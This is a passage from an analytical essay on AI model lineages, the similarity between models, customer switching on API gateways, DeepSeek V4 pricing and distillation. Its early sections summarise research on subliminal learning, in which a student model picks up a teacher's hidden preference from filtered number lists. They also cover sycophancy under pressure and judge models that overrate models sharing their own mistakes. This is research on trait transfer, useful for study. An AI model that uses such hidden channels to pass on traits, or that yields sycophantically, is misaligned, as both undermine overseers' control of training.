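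The sibling result also has a behavioural version. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines which questions lead a model to give way under pressure. A late training checkpoint of the released model predicted these questions best, a sibling from the same base did much worse, and the base itself did worst. The pattern was different for models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a usable assistant, apparently pushes siblings in partly the same direction, but it does not remove the base's influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained to score other models' answers keep some of their base's value biases, with gaps that narrow during training but do not close.

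Some abilities rarely arise through fine-tuning. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same Hugging Face data and found that only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text models, or 0.2 percent, could also handle images. Of the fine-tunes that could handle images, 94.5 percent had a parent that already could. The ability entered through a few founder models, which needed new data and new components, and then spread to their descendants. If long-horizon competence is similarly hard to add, the hundreds of thousands of derivatives supply little of the variation that selection on it would need. That variation would have to come from the few developers who train base models.

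### Inheritance between lineages

Traits also pass between models with no common ancestor, much as bacteria pick up genes from unrelated neighbours. Developers publish methods, and rivals adopt them. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, including what failed, which papers seldom report. A developer can also distil a rival's model.

This kind of copying makes market shares harder to use as evidence. Suppose one developer gains customers with a better training method, and every rival copies the method within six months. The whole market now uses the method, partly because customers rewarded it, but the inventor's share may end up where it began.

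Training on another model's outputs can also transfer traits that nobody meant to copy. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who reported this in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, call it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but in some cases it answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

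Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if teacher and student began with the same weights, a training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects. In their experiments, transfer through numbers largely required both models to share a base.

Later work suggests that a shared base matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from small open models. They counted a transfer when a student favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

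| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), number lists from a Qwen teacher led a Qwen student to name the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000.

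The advantage of a shared base may depend on how the student learns. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of on finished lists of numbers, students from the teacher's own base had no consistent advantage. Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones this way, but a rival that can see only a model's finished answers cannot use this method.

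Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In one test, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a very small model.

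Skills may pass from teacher to student in the same way as a fondness for cats. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports that a student with the same ancestor as its teacher recovered a substantial part of the teacher's gain on one coding benchmark, but almost none on a second, where the teacher had barely improved. Two students without a compatible ancestor gained nothing measurable, although those teacher-student pairs also differed in size and in other ways. If these results hold for ordinary distillation, a popular teacher's quirks could spread to its students even if no customer favoured them, most easily within the teacher's own lineage.

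### How alike models have become

With so much copying, one would expect models from different developers to be alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and compared the meaning of their answers, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, both began a description of some phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the best-known result, 25 models wrote metaphors for time, and most of their answers compared it to a river.

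But answers to the same request are bound to have something in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original answers passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of their similarity. Neither study compared the models with people, whose answers may well also resemble one another.

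Shared mistakes are better evidence, because there are many ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would produce part of this agreement even among unrelated models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much agreement counts as "excess" depends heavily on the baseline and on the choice of models and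 questions.

Forecasts by different models look even more alike, but the correlation between them is hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If two forecasters answered "50 percent" to every question, their errors would correlate perfectly, because the outcomes are the same for both. The errors of good human forecasters would also be highly correlated.

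Similar models can become even more similar when developers use one model to grade others. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. A developer that uses such a judge to pick its next release will tend to favour variants that make the judge's mistakes.

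### Repeated inventions and the cost of sameness

Models can become alike through separate invention as well as copying. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 features of model design that different groups invented three to five times each. Biologists call this convergent evolution, as when several animal groups evolved camera-like eyes. One of the 14 features is attention, which lets a model weigh different parts of its input. Attention still had four origins under a stricter test that required different fields of application and no shared authors. These origins may not be fully independent, because researchers read papers from other fields. But if several groups would have found a useful design anyway, keeping it secret only delays its spread.

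Spiro also collected 568 experiments in which researchers removed a component from a model. Removal made the model worse in 68 percent of cases and better in 13 percent. By comparison, 1 to 6 percent of mutations are beneficial in the organisms he lists. He attributes the difference to engineers searching with a purpose. But the 13 percent figure seems unreliable. All the improvements came from experiments that a language model had extracted from papers, and none came from the experiments in his wider collection that people had picked out by hand. Researchers also choose which removals to try and which to report.

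Whatever its cause, sameness weakens selection. When customers keep a fixed share of the models, as breeders do with their animals, the selection differential, S, shrinks in step with the standard deviation. If customers instead shift their spending in proportion to the differences they see, S shrinks faster, because it equals the selection gradient times the variance:

S = βσ²

Halving the standard deviation, σ, cuts S to a quarter. If each extra point on a benchmark raises a model's relative success by 0.01, S is 1 point when σ is 10 points and 0.25 when σ is 5. When σ is smaller, outages, advertising and other luck account for more of the change in market shares.

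Models that perform about the same on a short test can still differ greatly over a long job. Suppose one model gets 99.9 percent of steps right and another 99.8 percent, and that a single mistake ruins the work. On a test of 20 steps, they succeed 98 and 96 percent of the time, a difference few customers would notice. Over 1,000 steps, they succeed 37 and 14 percent of the time. Real agents can often catch and repair their mistakes, which would change these numbers, but models may also differ in this ability. Selection may therefore have more variation in long-horizon competence to act on than short tests suggest, provided that somebody waits for the results and can tell which model produced them.

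## How quickly customers switch models: evidence from three gateways

The family trees on Hugging Face show which models developers build on, but not which models people use. Gateways give better evidence of use. A gateway is a service that passes requests to many developers' models, so the company running it can count how much work each model gets each week. Vercel, Databricks and OpenRouter each run a gateway and publish some of their counts. On these gateways, a model can lose most of its share within six weeks. But many companies need weeks or months of work to replace a model in software they already depend on.

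All three companies have something to sell. Vercel hosts websites and sells tools for building them. Its *AI Gateway production index*, from May 2026, covers seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. Databricks sells data software to businesses, along with a router that picks a model for each coding task. Its AI Index draws on its gateway's customers, more than 10,000 organisations according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). OpenRouter sells access to more than 300 models, mostly to software developers, and over half of its usage comes from outside the United States. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its records in *State of AI*, mainly for the 13 months to November 2025. Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

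Gateway companies profit when customers use several models and move work among them. Their customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. Gateway data therefore probably overstates how fast customers in general switch. It also leaves out people who only use ChatGPT in OpenAI's own app.

### New versions of the same model

Customers switch fastest from one version of a model to the next. In October 2025, Vercel's customers divided their traffic to Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced line of models, among versions 3.7, 4 and 4.5. By January 2026, most of it went to 4.5. When Sonnet 4.6 came out, it took most of the Sonnet traffic by its first full month. Customers of Opus, a more expensive Anthropic line, mainly used version 4.1 in October, 4.5 in January and 4.6 in April, when 4.7 already had about a quarter of Opus traffic.

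The older versions stayed available on the gateway throughout, so Anthropic did not force customers to move by switching them off. Vercel's conclusion that developers no longer set the timetable for upgrades is a little too strong, since developers still decide when to release new versions and can steer customers with prices and recommendations.

Newer figures point to even faster turnover. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports from Vercel's data that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. The two figures are consistent, because if each model's traffic halved every six weeks and new models steadily took up the rest, a little over 60 percent of traffic would be on models less than two months old.

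It is less clear how much of this is selection for any trait. Some customers may move to the next version only because it has a higher number. If every customer did that, the whole change would be transmission in the terms of Price's equation, and none of it would be selection.

Other customers compare versions before they switch. Databricks declined to replace Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 for its own staff because the gain did not justify the extra cost, according to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026). Databricks later made Opus 5.5 the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, after measuring a 29 percent lower cost per session than with the previous model. Refusals like the one over Opus 5 are good evidence of selection because they show that customers don't adopt every new version.

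When customers choose between two versions from the same developer, that developer's way of building models survives whichever version wins. Customers' choices between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, can help Anthropic decide which of its latest changes to keep, but they don't compare its way of building models with any other developer's.

### The first six weeks of Opus 5.5

Databricks plots each model's weekly share of tokens on a public chart. Le Fil IA, a French news site where AI agents write the articles and no person reads them before publication, gives figures for two of the models. Between late September and early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2 to 38 percent of the tokens that Databricks' customers used on proprietary models. Over the same six weeks, Claude Fable 5.1, a more expensive Anthropic model, fell from 5.5 to 0.6 percent.

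These are very large changes by the standards of biology. Fable's share fell ninefold, halving about every two weeks. Customers went from using 1.3 tokens on Opus 5.5 for each one on Fable 5.1 to using 63, so the ratio nearly doubled every week. A similar drop in Lewontin's evening primroses took more than two generations.

Growth in total traffic cannot explain the fall in Fable's share, because total traffic would have had to grow ninefold in six weeks for Fable's own traffic to stay level.

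Coding test scores don't explain the switch to Opus 5.5 either, since it passed 89 percent of the tasks on Databricks' own coding benchmark, compared with 96 percent for Fable 5.1. Price is the likelier reason. Journal du Net's *Anthropic dégaine Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as being as strong as Fable 5.1 and 60 percent cheaper. But several things happened at once. Lellouche (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 et GPT-6 Sol sortent le même jour*, reports that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the same day in September that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and that both companies cut their prices.

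The rise of Opus 5.5 looks more dramatic than it was because the first figure dates from within days of its launch, when any successful model's share climbs steeply. It is also unclear where the new traffic came from. Opus 5.5 gained 31 percentage points and Fable 5.1 lost only 5, so at least 26 points came from other models. These probably included older versions of Opus and Sonnet, which appear on the same chart, in which case much of the shift was again from one Anthropic model to another.

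Le Fil IA reports that Databricks' customers relied mostly on Anthropic in the middle of the year, that OpenAI then gained ground with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and that Opus 5.5 restored Anthropic's lead. This order cannot be quite right for GPT-6 Sol, which came out on the same day as Opus 5.5, but the lead may still have passed between the two developers.

### Switching between developers

DeepSeek's rise on Vercel's gateway is a clearer case. Its share of tokens rose from less than 1 percent in April 2026 to 22.6 percent in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that by July DeepSeek was second only to Anthropic. In personal assistants, Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in one month, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek. Price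 had a lot to do with DeepSeek's rise, as the case of DeepSeek V4 will show.

The leading open-weight models also lost share on OpenRouter, though over a longer period. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models regularly accounted for more than half of all open-weight tokens there. By late 2025, no single model had more than about a quarter. Aubakirova and colleagues find that open-weight models tend to lose share when their developers stop improving them.

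Large customers can move this fast because they already use many models. Vercel counted how many models each team used regularly in April 2026:

| Team's requests in the month | Average number of models in regular use |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 8 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 18 |
| More than 10 million | 35 |

The figure of 35 is less impressive than it sounds. A model counts as being in regular use if a team sent it 100 requests that month. For a team with 10 million requests, that is one in 100,000, so the 35 could easily include many models the team was only trying out. Many of the models also don't compete with each other. A typical application might use a cheap model to sort incoming requests, a powerful one to reason about the hard ones, and a third to read screenshots.

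A team that has already connected 35 models can shift a tenth of its work to a different developer without signing up a new supplier. Vercel compares such a switch to changing a setting, and expects traffic to redistribute within hours if a developer raises its prices or has an outage. The gateway also redirects some requests automatically. About 3.5 percent of requests succeed only after a first attempt fails and the gateway sends them to an alternative, so server problems at one developer can increase traffic to another.

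Databricks also reports how many companies use more than one developer's models, but its measure tends to rise over time whatever customers do. It counts every developer a company has used since 20 July 2026. A company that tried a second developer once in August therefore still counts as using two in November.

First-day figures are even weaker evidence. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that the share of teams using Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, within 24 hours of its launch was more than twice the first-day share for any other recent model. That measures curiosity, and perhaps good publicity. It would take weeks to see whether those teams moved real work to Jev.

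Customers who switch also don't always choose the best model they can find. Tunguz calculates in *Model release exhaustion* that about 84 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter's named top models go to models below the state of the art. Apparently, a cheaper model is good enough for most work.

### Customers who stay

Aubakirova and colleagues also used OpenRouter's records to measure how long users stay with a model. They grouped users into cohorts by the month they started using a model and followed each cohort through later months. Most cohorts shrank quickly, but two kept many more of their users. About 40 percent of the May 2025 cohort for Claude 4 Sonnet and of the June 2025 cohort for Gemini 2.5 Pro were still using the model at month five. If users left at a steady rate, each of these cohorts would lose about 17 percent of its remaining users a month and halve in just under four months.

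Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. On their account, some users have a job that no existing model can do. They try each new model on it until one works, then build their software around that model and stop looking. The first model to solve the problem keeps these users even after rivals catch up, and people who arrive later have less reason to stay. GPT-4o mini fits the pattern. Its launch-month cohort was loyal, but it quickly lost users from every later cohort. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal cohort.

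The explanation is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. Aubakirova and colleagues saw only each request's metadata, such as its time, model and length, not its content, so they could not check whether the loyal users had a problem that earlier models had failed to solve. People who adopt a model in its first month may be heavier users who stay longer with any model. And with many models and monthly cohorts, a few cohorts will stand out by chance.

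The 40 percent also includes people who had mostly moved on. A user counts as retained in any month they use the model, even after a gap and however little they use it. Someone who gave Claude 4 Sonnet all their work in May and a handful of requests in October would count the same as someone who never left. Some DeepSeek cohorts shrank and then grew again as users returned. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their purposes.

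### What a switch costs

Companies report replacing models less readily than the fast switching on gateways would suggest. In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it.

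Of those that had swapped models, 70 percent said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36 percent said it took more than a month. Only 13 percent described it as almost effortless, which is how Vercel describes switching for its largest customers. In 55 percent of cases, the new model did as well as the old one or better. In the other 45 percent, or about a fifth of everyone surveyed, performance dropped and the company had to rework the application or go back to the original model.

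Much of the difficulty comes from what engineers build around a model. They write prompts that suit it, connect it to tools, and design tests around the mistakes it tends to make. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that the code around a model, called a harness, can matter more than the choice among leading models. Box now tests models and harnesses in pairs.

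Fine-tuning also makes switching models harder, because a company that has trained a model on its own examples has to train the replacement too. This is partly why PayPal decided to fine-tune less.

The effort of switching models affects selection in two ways. First, customers switch only when the difference between models is large enough to justify the work. If replacing a model takes a month of an engineer's time, a slightly better rival will not win the business, even if many people notice that it is better. Second, the effort favours the incumbent in comparisons. A company that tries a new model with the old model's prompts is testing how well the new model handles instructions written for a different one. Some of the 45 percent may have rejected a better model for that reason.

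The sources count different things, which partly explains how shares on gateways can move so fast when replacing a model is so laborious. VentureBeat counts people's answers about their companies, while the gateways count tokens, so a few very large customers can change a model's share a lot.

How easily customers switch also depends on the kind of work. A programmer who picks a model from a menu each morning has almost nothing to rebuild, and neither does a team that uses a model for a one-off job. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, told Marshall that he would happily let a small model finish an open-source coding challenge that a larger one had started, but that in a working product he would "probably stick to the existing model".

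Growth probably explains much of the rest. Vercel's token volume rose by 29 percent in June 2026. At that rate, traffic more than doubles in three months (1.29³ = 2.15), and the added traffic makes up 53 percent of the new total. If all the added traffic came from new applications built on new models, those models would account for more than half of Vercel's traffic even if no existing application had switched.

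One month of such growth accounts for only 22 percent of the new total, so growth alone could not have given Sonnet 4.6 most of its family's traffic by its first full month unless that family was growing much faster than the gateway as a whole. Still, growth can make a gateway's shares change faster than its existing customers switch models.

### Compared with firms

Economists who describe markets as a form of selection, as Alchian did, mostly have firms in mind. Firms change much more slowly. Official statistics for rich countries typically show about a tenth of businesses closing in a year. If every firm faced that risk each year, half of them would be gone after about six and a half years. On the same assumption of steady loss, the figures for AI models come out like this:

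| What declines | Evidence | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Fable 5.1 among Databricks' customers | 5.5% to 0.6% in six weeks | 2 weeks |
| Traffic of a model on Vercel | Half-life that Cawley reports | 6 weeks |
| Loyal cohorts on OpenRouter | 40% left at month five | 4 months |
| Firms in rich countries | About 10% close each year | 6.6 years |

The rows measure different things, and Fable 5.1 is an extreme case because it fell so far. Even so, a model on Vercel's gateway loses half its traffic more than 50 times as fast as a population of firms loses half its members.

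Developers withdraw models more slowly than customers leave them. Anthropic, for example, has typically kept a model available for a year or more after its release and given customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring it. A model whose traffic halves every six weeks loses more than 99 percent of it within a year. Retirement therefore mostly removes models that customers have already left, though it does force companies that would rather not change a working system to switch.

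A developer's failure is a different event from either of these, and much rarer. A developer that loses half of its customers can release another model two months later and win them back. It can also survive for years with few customers if it has patient investors or a profitable parent company. The gateways' figures provide no evidence that commercial selection removes developers anywhere near as fast as bankruptcy removed agents from Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

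Market competition therefore probably takes years to select among recipes, though it may select among versions in weeks. When customers leave Google for DeepSeek, Google has a reason to change its recipe, but it may cut prices instead. The market removes a recipe only when its developer closes and the staff and methods scatter, and even then rivals may have copied the best parts.

### How much a choice can convey

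When a customer switches models, the choice among N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about the models. It conveys that much only if every candidate was equally likely to be chosen. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Le Fil IA reports that, by Databricks' estimate, a new flagship model has come out about once a week since May 2026. If the market chooses each week between the incumbent and one challenger, each choice carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, for a maximum of 52 bits a year. Tunguz counts about 20 releases a month from major developers. One monthly choice among 20 models carries at most log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, which also comes to about 52 bits a year.

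Fifty-two bits is only enough to store six letters of plain text, so the market's choices could never specify a large model's weights. Nearly all the information in a model has to come from its training, which draws on trillions of words of text and, increasingly, on records of how users behave.

The ceiling doesn't limit how much better the winner can be. If one of two models is twice as good as the other, a single bit is enough to pick it. If quality follows a normal distribution, the better of two random candidates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above.

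In practice, the market also conveys less than the ceiling allows, because many contests have a predictable winner. The information in a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the result is certain. If the new version beats the old one 95 percent of the time, each contest carries only 0.29 bits, or 15 a year. A market in which everybody always upgrades learns nothing from the upgrades.

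### Brand, bundles and default settings

Noise reduces the information further. Suppose that customers would pick the better model if they judged on quality alone, but that other influences reverse the outcome in a fraction e of contests. An otherwise even contest then carries 1 − H(e) bits about which model is better:

| Contests that noise reverses | Bits per contest | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
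| None | 1 | 52 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 28 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 10 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Information declines faster than accuracy. If the better model still wins three out of four contests, more than 80 percent of the information is lost.

Some of this noise cancels out. If each customer has a 40 percent chance of choosing the worse model, and they err independently, the majority of a thousand customers will almost certainly be right. One customer had a bad first session and another misread the price list, so their mistakes don't all favor the same model.

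Brand, bundling and default settings are more damaging because they push many customers in the same direction at once, so adding more of these customers doesn't make the result more reliable. A well-known brand attracts people who have never compared it with anything else. A company whose office software includes a model has a reason to use it even if a rival is better, because it has already paid for it.

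Defaults can also let one decision move thousands of users to a new model. Databricks, which rolls out new models to 12,000 employees, made Opus 5.5 the default in its coding tool, a decision that could shift the work of many programmers. Such a decision may be better informed than thousands of casual choices if the people making it test the models carefully. But even if they don't, the gateway records a large shift in tokens that looks as if many users each chose the new model.

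Routers concentrate decisions further. Varun Talwar, co-founder of Tetrate, which sells a router, says some customers no longer care which model they get and tell the company to "put whatever string you want" in the model setting. Those customers' choices therefore provide no information about the models. Tetrate chooses for them using its own tests as a proxy for model quality, and the models that do well on those tests get the traffic.

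### Why separate tasks convey more

A market that chooses a model separately for each task can convey much more information than one that picks a single winner. Vercel divides its traffic into eight kinds of use, including coding agents, education, recruiting and back-office work. If each kind had its own weekly contest, the maximum would rise from 52 to 416 bits a year.

The higher ceiling only helps if the results of the eight contests can differ, because if the same model won all eight every week, seven of the results would add nothing. On Vercel's gateway, the results clearly differ. In April 2026, Anthropic had 71 percent of the tokens in back-office work but only 7 percent in consumer applications, while Google had 11 percent in back-office work and 28 percent in consumer applications.

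Comparing a model's share across different kinds of task helps its developer identify which trait customers are rewarding. Total share doesn't show whether a model owes its success to price, speed, accuracy or a famous name. A model that wins on tasks where mistakes do serious harm, but loses where they matter little, is more likely to be accurate and expensive.

Exact market shares carry more information than the name of the winner. A share measured to the nearest percentage point can convey up to 6.7 bits. The limit of 52 bits a year therefore applies only to learning which of two models won each week, and developers who study gateway data closely can learn more. But each week's shares largely repeat the previous week's, and the information is divided among all the traits that customers care about.

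Fast switching also limits how well the market's choices can reflect results that appear late. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, about 1 percent of it is left when a fault appears after nine months. A cohort that shrinks like the loyal ones on OpenRouter would still have about 19 percent of its users. Customers who are slow to switch may therefore supply much of the market's evidence about such faults.

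## DeepSeek V4 and the market for cheap models

DeepSeek V4 is a pair of open-weight models from spring 2026. The cheaper one, V4 Flash, launched at $0.14 per million tokens of input and $0.28 per million tokens of output. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), comparable Anthropic models cost roughly 20 to 50 times as much, and other cheap models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, cost 8 to 12 times as much. DeepSeek went from almost nothing on Vercel's gateway to second place in three months:

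| Month (2026) | DeepSeek's tokens | Open-weight models' spend | Anthropic's tokens | Anthropic's spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | under 1% | under 4% | 26% | 61% |
| May | 17% | under 4% | 32% | 65% |
| June | 22.6% | under 4% | 32% | 61% |
| July | about 25% | 8.6% | 30% | 65% |

"Spend" here means tokens multiplied by the developer's published price, so it ignores discounts.

### What DeepSeek displaced

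Google lost the most share, falling from 38 percent of tokens in April to 10.7 percent in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Total volume on Vercel's gateway grew about two and a half times over those months, so Google's share could fall without its token count falling. Its token count was roughly flat until June, then fell by nearly 30 percent in July. Even if all of those lost tokens went to DeepSeek, they would make up only about a fifth of DeepSeek's July volume. April was also a high starting point for Google, whose share of spend had jumped from 8 to 21 percent in a single month as customers took up its cheap Gemini Flash model.

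By May, DeepSeek had 49 percent of the tokens in coding agents. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developer MiniMax, which had both handled a lot of that work at low prices in April, lost share. Anthropic's share of all tokens rose in the same month. DeepSeek therefore seems to have displaced other cheap models and picked up a great deal of new work, without taking much from expensive ones.

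Some of the new work might have gone to Anthropic's Opus if nothing cheaper had been good enough, so Vercel goes too far in concluding that DeepSeek and Opus "were never competing". Two other Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, do appear to compete for more demanding work. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and accounted for nearly all of the growth in open-weight spend in July. By August, open-weight models had 56 percent of the gateway's tokens (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*) but only 14 percent of estimated spend (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*).

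Vercel argues that price alone can't explain V4's rise, because cheap models had long been on the gateway without attracting this much work. It concludes that customers must have tested V4 and found it good enough. The inference is reasonable, but Vercel's index reports traffic and prices, not the results of customers' tests.

### Why Anthropic kept the money

In July, the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from everyone else. Vercel attributes this to buyers paying more per token where mistakes do more harm. Someone using a personal assistant can usually correct a bad answer quickly, while a mistake in a company's back office may cause legal or financial trouble.

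The June figures fit this well, but the April figures don't. In June, back-office agents used 5 percent of the tokens and accounted for 14 percent of the spend, making them the most expensive kind of work per token. In April, back-office work was among the cheapest, with 15 percent of the tokens and only 6 percent of the spend. The cost of an invoicing error surely didn't change that much in two months.

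The April figures are probably wrong. Vercel's shares for the different kinds of work add up to about 120 percent for tokens and 80 percent for cost. Anthropic's models also handled 71 percent of back-office tokens that month, at more than twice the gateway's average price, which makes it hard to believe that back-office work was cheap. Vercel presented April as support, but the figures don't provide it, and they aren't much of a counterexample either.

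Other explanations fit the later months about as well. Hard tasks need a strong model even when mistakes would do little harm, and Vercel doesn't measure the harm from mistakes in any of its categories. Business applications also tend to have paying clients, while many consumer applications serve people who pay little or nothing. In June, spending per token was about twice as high for business applications as for consumer ones, which could simply reflect what the developers of each can afford.

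Habit also affects which models companies use. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues examined the tasks that Databricks' own engineers gave to coding agents. About a quarter were simple and 60 percent were of medium difficulty, yet the default models were the most expensive ones. Some of Anthropic's revenue presumably comes from companies that haven't examined their own use in this way.

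Anthropic's prices also raise its share of spend. Its cheapest model on the gateway, Haiku 4.5, costs about two thirds of the average price per token, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth of the average and V4 Flash a sixteenth. Anthropic's customers therefore have to go to another company when they want a very cheap model, which OpenAI's customers don't have to do.

Still, Anthropic held more than 60 percent of spend in every month that Vercel measured, even though customers on its gateway can switch providers with a one-line change. Many buyers evidently think the premium gets them something, but we can't tell from their spending whether they get fewer costly mistakes. A buyer who can't check the work may well pay more for a trusted name as insurance.

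### The falling price of a given performance

The newest large study of AI prices is *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

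The price of reaching some scores has fallen much faster than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 reached that score in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold, which is about 80-fold per year.

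The rate differs by task partly because the price of a token is only one of three things that determine what a solved task costs:

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model writes four times as many tokens and succeeds equally often, the cost of a correct answer falls only 2.5-fold. Models have become better at hard problems largely by writing out more reasoning, so cheaper tokens help less there than on questions that need only a short answer. Erol and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, but only 3.2-fold on the much harder AIME 2024. Epoch AI had already found large differences between tasks a year and a half before Roodman's report (Adamczewski 2025, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally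 across tasks*).

The first model to reach a given score is often expensive because its developer has not yet made it efficient, so the earliest price drops tend to be large. A small model may also learn some kinds of tasks easily from a larger model and others hardly at all.

Buyers who don't look for the cheapest suitable model save much less. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52 percent, whereas Roodman finds a 13-fold drop. Much of the gap probably arises because Roodman follows the best bargain at each date, while Zhu follows the whole market. Zhu also finds that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's estimate of the yearly price decline is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.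 Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points, even though the ranking of models barely changed.

Price competition is strongest among cheap models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, with no clear trend among flagship models.

### How distillation works

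Better chips and more efficient designs account for some of the fall in prices. Distillation is another way to make a cheap model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, 2015) describes the standard method. A developer collects a large set of prompts, ideally similar to what customers will ask, and has a large model (the teacher) answer them. At each step, the teacher assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A smaller model (the student) reads the same text and assigns its own probabilities. A loss function measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss slightly. The developer repeats this over a very large number of tokens.

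A common loss function is

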